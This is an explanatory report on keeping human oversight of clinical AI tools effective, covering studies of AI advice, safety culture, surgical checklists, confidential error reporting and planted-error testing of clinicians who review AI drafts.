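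Consultations were 29 percent shorter for patients who used PreA on their own than for those who did not (3.1 against 4.4 minutes), and patients found communication easier. To check for copying, the researchers collected 576 physicians' notes on patients who had used PreA and 300 on patients who had not. They trained a program to tell the two groups apart using two thirds of the notes, then tested it on the rest. It scored 0.57 on F1, which combines the share of PreA notes the program found with the share of its PreA labels that were correct. Tossing a coin would also score about 0.57 with this mix of notes.

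The test could detect a widespread change in physicians' writing, such as most of them adopting PreA's phrasing, but it would probably miss occasional copying. If physicians had copied 5 percent of the reports and the program had recognised every copy, its score would have risen only to about 0.59, too small a change to distinguish from chance with about 290 test notes.

The researchers also deliberately kept physicians from pasting the report into the record by showing it on the patient's phone. The result is therefore weak evidence about tools that put a draft directly into a clinician's inbox.

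Different wording does not show independent judgement either, because a physician can accept a wrong diagnosis and write it in their own words. In a separate comparison, physicians' diagnoses agreed with PreA's in 67 percent of cases and disagreed in no more than 6 percent, and the remaining notes were blank. This agreement could mean that PreA influenced the physicians or that both were right. The Madrid copilot trial could separate these explanations because it recorded hidden suggestions for comparison. PreA never interviewed the patients in the control group, so there were no suggestions for those patients to compare with the physicians' diagnoses.

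### Where live results and simulations differ

Both the live studies and simulations such as the Madrid trial show that AI advice can improve clinicians' decisions on average. In experiments with planted errors, people mostly err by following bad advice, because the researchers supply so much of it. At Penda, most advice was sound, and clinicians failed to act on good advice more often than they followed bad advice. These findings are compatible, since a clinician can ignore many good warnings and still accept a bad one. The review of the first version found harmful advice in 67 final notes.

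Penda's background recordings could help measure how often wrong advice turns a clinician's right decision into a wrong one with real patients. Researchers could compare visits in which clinicians saw wrong advice with visits in which the software produced similar advice but kept it hidden. So far, estimates come almost entirely from simulations.

The largest gap in the evidence is how AI advice affects patients' health. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026), a systematic review published in October, still describes these effects as uncertain. The Penda studies were too short to capture most delayed harm from a missed cancer or poorly controlled blood pressure, and too small to measure rare deaths. They also do not show whether clinicians would keep their improved habits, or lose skills, if the tool were switched off.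 Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite. Penda alone handles about 400,000 visits a year, so finding enough patients would be easier than obtaining their consent and following them up.

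## What is safety culture, and what does it add to written policy?

Safety culture adds the conditions people need to follow a written policy: enough time, the freedom to stop the work, and colleagues who take doubts seriously. A hospital can require clinicians to review every AI-drafted reply and still leave them too rushed to read the patient's message. Studies of drug errors and surgical checklists make it plausible that these conditions matter, but most of the evidence is correlational. Very few researchers have measured safety culture together with the use of generative AI.

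### From Chernobyl to hospitals

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) used it in a report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. INSAG is an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The nuclear industry adopted the term without agreeing on what it meant, so the panel proposed a definition in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), often called INSAG-4. The panel defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes of an organisation and its people that put plant safety first and give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance".

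Both managers and staff contribute to safety culture. Managers provide clear responsibilities, suitable equipment and enough experienced people to do the work without rushing. Staff question what they are doing, follow procedures carefully and tell others about problems. The panel warned that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. For example, a clinician might review drafts by opening each one, scrolling to the end and clicking "approve".

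INSAG expected every organisation to respond that it already did all this, so it added a long list of questions for self-examination. They include what an operator would do if a step in a written procedure looked like a mistake, how managers control overtime, and whether staff report errors they corrected immediately. Such questions are harder to answer with a slogan. A clinic could likewise ask what happened the last time a clinician thought a draft was unsafe.

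The 1991 definition did not end the disagreement. *What is safety culture?* by RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, lists four others, ranging from "a safety ethic" to "the way we do things around here". Definitions this vague make it easy for investigators to judge a hospital's culture by whether it had an accident, and then use that culture to explain its safety record. The explanation is informative only if someone assessed the culture beforehand, using signs that others can check, such as unfilled shifts or the number of drafts that clinicians rejected.

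Talk of culture can also draw attention away from bad equipment. INSAG's first report on Chernobyl put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 the panel gave more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase the power when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down. A hospital makes a similar mistake if it urges clinicians to be more vigilant with software that hides the current prescription. INSAG-4 does not justify this, because it treats equipment, staffing and especially workload as part of safety culture.

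### Reporting errors and judging them fairly

The psychologist James Reason, of the University of Manchester, divided safety culture into parts that an organisation can work on separately. The aim is an informed culture, in which managers and staff know what is currently going wrong. It depends on four others:

- In a reporting culture, a clinician who catches the wrong lisinopril dose tells someone, even though the error harmed nobody.
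- In a just culture, managers do not punish honest mistakes but do hold people to account for recklessness.
- In a flexible culture, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. A nurse who sees three wrong doses in a morning can have the tool switched off without waiting for a committee.
- In a learning culture, managers find out why the drafts contained wrong doses and change the software or the way people use it.

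Ireland's health service, the HSE, includes a version of Reason's list in its material on just culture. It also gives a definition under which staff must have the skills, support and time to take part in safety work.

People will not report errors if they expect punishment. Reason (2000), writing for doctors in the BMJ, therefore argued that a reporting culture requires a just culture, in which staff agree on the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. INSAG-4 similarly accepts discipline for gross negligence or repeated failings, but not sanctions that encourage people to conceal errors.

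The line is easy to draw for a clinician who approves hundreds of drafts unopened despite having time to read them, but harder for one who skims because the clinic allows 30 seconds per draft. Reason suggested asking whether an equally qualified colleague would have done the same in the same circumstances. By that test, missing one of the planted errors in the MedStar simulation would rarely count as reckless, since most physicians missed each of them. Reason also wrote that aviation organisations that had tried to build a just culture judged only about 10 percent of the acts contributing to bad events to be culpable. Staff could then report most unsafe acts without fear.

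Culture also affects how well several checks work together. Organisations protect themselves with layers of defence, each of which has gaps, and an accident happens when the gaps line up. Reason (1998) argued in *Achieving a safe culture* that culture is unusually capable of lining up these gaps because it reaches every part of the organisation.

Suppose a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each check every discharge summary. On four days out of five, each misses 20 percent of the errors. On the fifth day, managers press everyone to free up beds, and each misses 70 percent. On average, each person misses 30 percent. If their lapses were unrelated, 2.7 percent of errors would get past all three. But the pressure affects all three on the same day, so about 7.5 percent get through, nearly three times as many. These figures are invented, but they show why adding another reviewer may help less than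 expected in a hospital where everyone is in a hurry.

### Why better-led teams reported more errors

In the 1990s, the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, reports that units whose members rated their nurse manager more highly had higher rates of detected errors. Edmondson had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors.

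Edmondson's explanation was that the detected rate depends on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them:

detected errors = errors made × share that comes to light

Suppose one ward makes 20 errors a month and reports 5, while another makes 10 and reports 8. The second ward is safer but looks worse because it reports more errors. A hospital that ranked its wards by reported AI errors could likewise reward wards that underreport them.

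The units differed greatly in how they treated mistakes, according to Harvard Magazine. A nurse in one of the more punitive units recalled being treated after a mistake "like a two-year-old who had been bad". Nurse managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff. Edmondson called the climate in these units psychological safety, the belief within a team that members can raise doubts or admit mistakes without being punished.

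She described it as a feature of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than of whole organisations. A hospital-wide average can therefore hide a clinic where nobody dares to question the AI. The study covered only eight units and could not firmly establish her explanation. The well-led units might have made more errors. But it does show that a low count of reported errors is poor evidence of safety.

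### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers, notably Erik Hollnagel, distinguish work as imagined from work as done. A manager writing a review policy may picture a clinician with the patient's record open and no interruptions. The clinician may instead review drafts between appointments, with a nurse at the door and the record on another screen.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a survey at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of the 126 respondents, 56 used generative AI at least weekly for clinical documents such as referral letters and discharge summaries. These users reported checking an average of 70 percent of the outputs line by line, yet 36 of them had encountered an error that could have affected a patient's care if it had entered the record. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less.

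The true share is probably below 70 percent, because people who know they should check tend to overestimate how often they do. Most of these users had used ChatGPT, a public tool, so the figure may not apply to software a hospital has chosen and set up. The questionnaire did not measure safety culture, and it cannot show whether people skipped checks because they were short of time, confident in the tool or unaware that anyone expected a full check.

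Some staff do not know whether their workplace has an AI policy. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* (Carter, 2026) surveyed 1,136 US nurses recruited from an online panel. Of these, 47 percent said their workplace had a policy on AI in patient care, 32.5 percent said it had none, and 20.5 percent did not know.

The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advised looking for conflicts between an organisation's stated values and its actual practices, then finding out what drives the practices. If clinicians skip full checks because the checks keep patients waiting, telling them to follow the policy will achieve little. The hospital could instead limit the check to the items that matter most, such as doses and allergies. NHS England's *Safety culture* describes a similar approach, learning from everyday work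 as well as from accidents, and stresses that how an organisation makes a change matters as much as what it changes.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a well-known test of what happens when a promising check becomes a routine requirement. The surgical team confirms its 19 items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items cover facts, such as the patient's identity and whether they have received antibiotics. Others are meant to get people talking, so team members introduce themselves by name and the surgeon describes the steps that could go wrong.

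Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, studied the introduction of a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, rich and poor. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined what happened when nearly all hospitals in the province adopted such checklists.

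| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| How hospitals introduced it | Local leader, management support, feedback on weaknesses, training and a visit from the researchers | Public reporting of compliance, with no required team training |

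Both studies compared patients before and after the change, without a control group. The falls in deaths and complications were statistically significant at the eight hospitals but not in Ontario. The Ontario study was large enough to detect a similar effect. Its confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20 percent lower to 3 percent higher, whereas the death rate at the eight hospitals fell by nearly half.

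One explanation is that the eight hospitals changed how their teams worked, while many Ontario hospitals mainly added a form. Haynes and colleagues expected the benefit to come partly from "the associated culture changes". Urbach and colleagues note that other studies with large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checks.

Ontario's teams may also have completed the checklist less often than the records show. After June 2010, reported compliance across the province never fell below 98 percent. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, questioned such figures in an editorial covered in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it in only 39 percent of operations. The odds of death fell by 77 percent for patients with a complete checklist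 and did not fall for the others. But teams probably skip items more often in emergencies, when patients are sickest, so the checklist may not have caused much of that difference.

Other explanations do not involve culture or compliance. The first study may have overstated the benefit, because staff often take more care when they know researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The result was the same with or without an observer in the operating room, but all the teams knew their hospital was introducing something new. Urbach and colleagues also pointed out that no randomised trial had yet shown that the checklist worked.

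The patients differed too. In Ontario, 61 percent of the operations were outpatient procedures, and a fifth were on the eye. In the first study, deaths at the four hospitals in high-income countries fell only from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could be due to chance. Ontario's results therefore differ less from those of comparable hospitals than from the first study's overall results. In a commentary published by Longwoods, people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions, though they had a stake in the checklist's success.

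Details in both studies complicate the cultural explanation. At one of the eight hospitals, staff carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94 percent of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better teamwork, which the researchers could not measure, might explain this, but so might the Hawthorne effect. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals reported a special programme or training for the checklist, so few simply handed out a form. Urbach and colleagues assumed that early adopters were more enthusiastic about the checklist, yet those hospitals benefited no more than the others.

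Neither study measured safety culture, so the comparison cannot establish that culture made the difference. It does support the narrower conclusion that a nearly perfect record of completed checks does not show that the checks protect patients. This conclusion applies directly to logs of AI review.

### One sentence of policy in practice

Suppose the clinic treating the lisinopril patient adopts the policy "a clinician must review every AI output". Whether the clinician notices the swollen lips will depend largely on things the policy does not cover.

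Time is the most obvious of these. If the clinic schedules 40 minutes for a clinician's inbox and 40 drafts arrive, it has in effect allowed one minute to review each draft. The time is protected only if managers refuse to fill it with extra appointments on a busy day.

A workload limit determines what happens when more drafts arrive than the clinician can check. At two minutes each, the clinician can check 30 drafts in a protected hour. Without a limit, a clinician with 40 drafts will probably shorten each review, and managers may not notice because the log will still show 40 approvals. With a limit, the clinician reviews 30 and the other ten go to a colleague or wait. Some patients may get their replies later, but the people who can fix the shortage of review time will be able to see it.

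The clinician also needs permission to reject a draft or switch off the tool, and must believe it is safe to do so. Even if the software doesn't ask for a reason, rejecting a draft takes more work than approving it, because the clinician has to write the reply from scratch. If nobody has rejected a draft for six months, the drafts may be excellent, or staff may have learned that rejections lead to awkward questions.

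Staff learn what the clinic values from how managers react. Suppose one clinician clears 40 drafts in 20 minutes and another takes 80 minutes. A manager who sees only those times will praise the first and ask the second to speed up, and their colleagues will conclude that the clinic wants speed. INSAG recommended that incentives at nuclear plants depend on safety as well as output. It also wanted managers to use a delayed restart to show that safety comes first. A clinic manager could similarly tell the team how a slow reviewer spotted the swollen lips and telephoned the patient. At Penda, managers gave clinicians figures on unresolved alerts, which drew attention to something other than speed.

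Colleagues' reactions also affect whether people raise problems. If a junior doctor says in a meeting that the drafts often get doses wrong, and a senior doctor answers that everyone else manages, the junior will probably keep the next doubt private. If the senior asks to see the drafts instead, the team may discover that the software reads an outdated medication list. People who fear looking less capable may also hide that they used AI. *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* (2026) discusses this risk for consulting firms. In a hospital, hiding AI use would undermine any second check, because nobody can sample AI-drafted letters without knowing which ones they are.

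Managers can put some of this in writing. "Each clinician reviews at most 30 drafts in a protected hour and may discard any of them without giving a reason" is a better policy than the original sentence. But a written policy can't ensure that managers will keep the hour free when the waiting room is full, or that they will listen fairly to a worried junior clinician. Conversely, a campaign about speaking up will do little to help a clinician who has 30 seconds to review each draft. Before managers blame culture for a missed error, they should check whether the time and software they provided would have allowed anyone to catch it.

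### Few studies of safety culture and AI

No published study appears to have tested whether reviewers in teams with a stronger safety culture catch more errors in AI-drafted text. Few studies even measure both safety culture and attitudes to AI. Tawhari, Tumala and Tawhari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Nursing*, searched five databases for research from January 2021 to March 2026 on how nurses and other health workers view AI. Only one of the ten studies they included measured patient safety culture.

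That one appears to be *Solicitude toward artificial intelligence among health care providers* (Eldesoky, AlThubaity and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 238 staff at a university hospital in Saudi Arabia. Staff who knew more about AI and viewed it more favourably gave higher ratings on a standard safety culture questionnaire. Knowledge and attitudes together accounted for 60 percent of the variation in those ratings.

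The link between opinions about AI in general and opinions about topics like teamwork and error reporting is surprisingly strong. Part of it may arise because the same people answered both sets of questions, and some people rate everything favourably. The survey also cannot show whether a good safety culture makes staff more positive about AI or the reverse, and it did not measure how staff used generative AI.

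Like other questionnaires of its kind, this one measures only attitudes and perceptions, because staff rate their agreement with 42 statements about their hospital. A team that never discusses its mistakes may sincerely believe that it makes few. A hospital would learn more by comparing survey scores with what staff do, such as how many planted errors they catch.

*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the reviewer's situation. It surveyed 162 nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments who had used an AI system that suggests how urgently each patient needs care. Nurses who felt able to question or override its suggestions without blame viewed the system more favourably, and nurses with more favourable views were more willing to keep using it. This is some evidence that freedom to disagree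 with an AI need not put hospital staff off using it. But the study measured intentions, not whether nurses corrected wrong suggestions, and an urgency level is easier to check than a page of text.

Carter's survey did cover generative AI. Each additional point of supervisor support on a five-point scale was associated with about twice the odds of more frequent clinical use. Carter acknowledges that this does not show the use was safe. A supervisor might encourage nurses to use AI carefully, or just to use it to finish their notes sooner.

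These surveys questioned people only once. *Inclusive Leadership, Psychological Safety, AI Readiness, and Nurses’ AI Literacy* (2026) describes a longitudinal study, which can give a better idea of which change came first. However, it examines how well nurses understand AI, and the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training.

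## How can an organisation keep oversight working after launch?

An organisation can keep oversight working only if it continues to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Some hospitals now collect reports of AI errors from staff, but staff can't report errors they don't notice. A hospital therefore also has to reread signed documents, or plant errors and check whether reviewers catch them.

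### Twelve deployments and what their reports left out

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarised a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but no study reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI once it was in use. Yesil concluded that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent".

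That conclusion goes further than the finding. A paper on how a team built and introduced a tool may not mention who reads the error reports a year later, even if someone does. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a scoping review of how clinical staff take part in such projects, similarly found that studies described staff involvement inconsistently and often selectively, which obscured how long it continued. Yesil also doesn't give the 12-study review's title or authors, so a reader of the article cannot check what counted as a formal mechanism. Even if the 12 deployments were a random sample and their reports were complete, finding no formal mechanism in any of them would be compatible with up to about 26 percent of all deployments having one.

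Some organisations monitor their tools. Penda's managers, for example, tracked unresolved alerts for each clinician. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) cites research in which 61 percent of US hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally and 44 percent had tested it for bias on their own data. But a hospital can run such tests once and never repeat them. Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia, told Pulse+IT that organisations "invest in upfront validation and then move on". *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (The Medical Republic, 2026) reports that a year-long review by Australia's medicines and devices regulator found inadequate monitoring of some AI scribes. Continued oversight is therefore probably patchy, but the published studies do not show to what extent.

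### From a wrong draft to a warning for other hospitals

Suppose the clinician notices that the lisinopril draft ignores the swollen lips, discards it and phones the patient. The error harmed nobody, so this is a near miss. If the clinician had sent the draft and the patient's airway had swollen, it would have been an adverse event.

A hospital cannot investigate every correction. If 5 percent of drafts are wrong, a clinician who checks 40 a day and catches every error would file two reports a day. It can work to require a full report only when the error could have harmed a patient, and to collect the rest with a single click. The definition of a reportable problem should also cover problems that no single draft reveals. Examples in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance from the Joint Commission (the main US hospital accreditor) and the Coalition for Health AI, include biased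 outputs and a large drop in performance after an update.

Next, someone has to connect the error with the AI. Healthcare Innovation reports that Duke Health is adding a flag to its safety reporting system so that staff can mark incidents that involved an algorithm. Duke has also opened an inbox for AI problems that do not affect safety. MedStar's reporting system has a similar option, which Raj Ratwani calls "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else. For example, a nurse who finds the wrong dose in a sent reply may report a prescribing error without knowing that an LLM drafted the reply.

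Software can solve part of this problem by recording the tool's involvement automatically. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system in which readers can rate any AI output as they review it. A poor rating opens a short questionnaire with a fixed list of reasons. The platform also logs the input, output, time, model version and what the clinician did. For an LLM, the hospital also needs to save the original draft, because the same input may produce a different one the next day.

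At Duke, clinicians who understand AI help to classify the reports. They look for the root cause with the people responsible for the tool, but reach their own conclusion. In the lisinopril case, they would need to explain both why the draft was wrong and why the check failed or nearly failed. The software may have given the model an outdated medication list, or the model may not have used the correct one. The clinician may have had only 30 seconds to check the draft. If the hospital files the case under "human error", it will probably fix none of these problems.

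The hospital then has to look for other affected patients, because a software fault can repeat across many clinics before anyone recognises it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes how one health system prepared for this. Clinicians could write reusable tasks for an LLM that searches patient records, and they ran 752 such tasks a total of 15,322 times. The system gave each task an identifier and logged every use with its response and sources, so staff could retest tasks after a model change and trace which users a defect had affected.

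Only two of the 752 tasks had completed central review for use across the whole health system, so the logs were an important safeguard for the rest. Restricting who could write tasks had a drawback, because clinicians then developed them in personal documents that nobody monitored. The study followed the tool for only 29 days after the whole system gained access, which is too short to show whether staff will keep examining the logs.

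Finally, the hospital has to share the finding with others. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend a channel for the hospital to report errors to the vendor and for the vendor to announce updates that may call for a new check. A vendor could warn its other customers but may have commercial reasons to do so quietly or late. The guidance therefore also recommends confidential reports to an independent body, such as a Patient Safety Organization, which collects reports from many US hospitals. The hospital can also report to the FDA if the tool is a regulated device, but many drafting tools are not. Australia has a similar gap. In July, AAAiH (2026), an Australian alliance for AI in health care, called for immediate funding of surveillance to detect and communicate new risks from AI in routine use.

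### Why pilots report their own mistakes

A clinician who reports having signed a wrong dose takes a personal risk so that others can learn. US aviation has a way to reduce this kind of risk. After a 1974 airline crash revealed how little information the parties shared, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, it arranged within months for the space agency NASA to receive the reports instead.

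The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the procedure for reporting mistakes. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs above the assigned altitude, but no accident follows. The pilot sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable identification strip. NASA staff can contact the pilot with questions before they stamp the strip with the time and return it as a receipt, keeping no copy. They then delete anything else that could identify the people involved. NASA publishes what it learns and alerts the FAA to urgent hazards, but the FAA may not use the report to punish anyone.

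The FAA may still learn about the climb in some other way, for example from radar. It can then find that the pilot broke the rules, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

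The returned strip provides that proof. AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to qualify for the waiver, so the programme does not rely on altruism. A pilot who fears a penalty has the strongest reason to report. Pilots also have reason to trust the NASA analysts who read the reports, because NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

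Hospitals could not copy the system exactly. NASA forwards accident reports with the names attached, so a hospital equivalent would protect the clinician in a near miss but might not protect one whose patient was harmed. NASA also removes company names (NASA, 2021). An AI reporting system should remove the names of the clinician and the hospital but keep the product name and version, because hospitals cannot act on a warning about an unnamed AI scribe. As Edmondson's study of drug errors suggested, a count of voluntary reports is no substitute for an error rate.

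### The Joint Commission guidance

The joint guidance that CHAI (2025) announced on 17 September 2025 covers seven areas: governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, blinded reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. The part on reporting offers confidentiality much like NASA's. A hospital that also wanted the effect of the FAA's waiver would itself have to promise its staff a similar waiver.

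The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals planning their monitoring to consider how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong. Tools that inform clinical decisions need frequent checks, while those that help with documentation can have periodic ones. An ambient scribe helps with documentation, but physicians in the pilot at Davis found an error that risked serious harm in about one draft in 19. A hospital would therefore do better to classify a scribe by what could go wrong than by its label as a documentation tool.

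The recommended monitoring for hospitals focuses on the AI: testing its performance, comparing its outputs with known values, keeping its data current and building a dashboard. A hospital could do all of this and still not know what share of errors its clinicians catch, because the list does not include measuring it.

The guidance is voluntary. Palmieri and colleagues note that the Joint Commission had not made it a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. 24x7 reports that the commission has since launched a certification, which is also voluntary. Cost is a serious obstacle, since nearly two thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds and many lack the staff to audit an AI product. Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same evaluation, given that they leave the licensing of doctors to state agencies.

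Their argument is strong for tests of the model, which a shared laboratory could run once for everyone. It applies less well to tests of reviewers, whose detection rate depends on local workload and software. A shared laboratory could still prepare a set of planted errors, so a small hospital would only have to run the test.

### Measures of the reviewers' work

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, lists how often people override the AI among the figures to track after launch. Software can easily record this, along with the time between opening a draft and signing it. Neither figure directly measures whether the reviewer catches errors.

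| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance and edit rates | Long runs of approvals without a change | Errors in drafts that the reviewer edited only for style |
| Time to signature | Drafts signed faster than anyone could read them | Whether a slow reviewer was reading |
| Second reading of signed documents | Real errors that passed review | Errors that the second reader also overlooks |
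| Planted errors | The detection rate for known errors | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |

People read about 240 words a minute, so a clinician needs roughly two minutes to read a 480-word note. A clinician who signs after 15 seconds has not read all of it. Even a ten-minute delay doesn't prove that the clinician read the note, because a phone call may have interrupted them.

An organisation can also learn from disagreements between clinicians and the AI. Luckraj considers feedback from clinicians' overrides one of the most valuable controls at the virtual care service she led. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how one English hospital trust studied disagreements between clinicians and a fracture detection system, then used the lessons to write a checklist for later AI projects. But these methods start from a disagreement, so they cannot find a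 wrong output that the clinician accepted.

An organisation can keep oversight working after launch by reviewing the AI's output a second time. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, cautions that occasional ad hoc review will miss important failures and that reviewing every message will exhaust the reviewers. It recommends looking for signs that the findings lead to changes, such as new decision thresholds and growing agreement between automated and human evaluations. However, growing agreement can also mean that the human evaluators have started to defer to the software.

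When errors are rare, having a second person read real documents gives only an imprecise estimate of the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers corrected 30 errors in 1,000 drafts, and a second clinician then reads 100 of the signed documents and finds an error in two. That suggests about 20 errors remain across the 1,000 documents, so reviewers caught 30 of 50, or 60 percent. But two in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.2 and 7 percent, so the detection rate could be as low as 30 percent or as high as 93. If the second reader missed errors too, these estimates of the detection rate are too high.

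### Planted errors

Airport security staff face a similar problem, because they search X-ray images for weapons they almost never see. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener flags the object or lets the bag pass, and a message then reveals that the weapon was a test. The airport learns how often its screeners find weapons, and the screeners get practice and immediate feedback.

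Tests with planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common. In a 2005 laboratory experiment modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. A clinic that plants many errors will therefore probably measure a better detection rate than its reviewers achieve on ordinary days.

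A clinic could plant an error by changing 10 mg to 20 mg in a correct draft, or by deleting a sentence about swollen lips. When the clinician clicks send, the software must stop the message, show the error and restore the correct text. If that safeguard fails, the clinic will have told a patient the wrong dose. Using messages from fictitious patients is safer, but clinicians may recognise them and take more care than usual.

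Suppose the clinic plants 50 errors and its clinicians catch 30. The detection rate is 60 percent, and the usual approximation gives its margin of error at 95 percent confidence:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.136

The true rate is therefore likely to lie between about 46 and 74 percent. If the LLM makes errors in 50 of every 1,000 drafts, and these are as easy to spot as the planted ones, between 13 and 27 wrong drafts will pass review. Halving the margin of error would take 200 planted errors. If one draft in every 100 contains a planted error, a clinician who reviews 40 drafts a day would need 125 working days to get through even 50 planted errors, but a team of ten could finish in two and a half weeks.

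The clinic should also report the result by type of error. If 25 of the planted errors were wrong doses and 25 were omissions, clinicians might have caught 22 of the wrong doses but only 8 of the omissions. The overall rate of 60 percent would not show the clinic that omissions needed a different kind of check.

### When monitoring turns into punishment

A manager who used these results to rank the clinicians would be rewarding and reprimanding them largely for luck. With 50 planted errors split among ten clinicians, each sees only five. Even if all ten have a true detection rate of 60 percent, on average about three of them will catch two errors or fewer, and there is a better than even chance that at least one will catch all five.

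Staff can also improve their figures without improving their reviews. If managers track how long notes take to sign, a clinician can leave a note open during a phone call, or change a comma if they track unedited notes. Clinicians who expect a reprimand may stop reporting the errors they let through.

A hospital could borrow the FAA's solution and keep individual results away from anyone who decides on pay or promotion. Clinicians would see their own results, and managers would see the team's. If the team catches 70 percent of planted errors in the morning and 40 percent at the end of the day, managers should look at the schedule before looking at individuals.

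With full anonymity, a clinician who misses nearly everything would carry on unnoticed. The hospital could give anyone with a very low score a second, larger test, then coaching if the score is still very low. In line with just culture, it could reserve discipline for recklessness.

### Skill after months of AI use

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators lose the skills they need to take over from a machine. The most discussed recent evidence in medicine is a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published it in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in August 2025. The AI in the study analysed live video and marked possible polyps on the screen, but it was not generative.

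Four Polish centres introduced the tool at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which the date determined whether a colonoscopy was done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared the adenoma detection rate for colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

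| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and remained significantly lower after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The doctors may have come to rely on the marks and searched less thoroughly without them.

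But the study was observational, and other things changed when the AI arrived. Critics, among them the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani, pointed out that the centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, up from 795), so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The last row of the table also raises some doubt, because even with AI, doctors found adenomas slightly less often than they had before it was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered both later rates, but so could a general decline in skill.

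Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the ability but lost the habit of searching carefully, which would probably be easier to restore. A better test would follow centres that adopt AI alongside similar centres that do not, and check whether detection recovers when the AI is switched off for longer. The result does not transfer directly to LLMs, because spotting a polyp on video and noticing a missing warning in a letter are different skills. But it is still a reason for hospitals to measure how well their staff work without AI.

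*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which endoscopists expressed concern about dependence on AI, and adds that oversight is meaningful only if the clinician can proceed safely when the system is unavailable. A hospital could test this by switching off its drafting tool for a planned session and having a second clinician compare the results with those from ordinary days. Choosing the sessions at random, as the Polish trial did with its dates, would make busy days less likely to distort the comparison.

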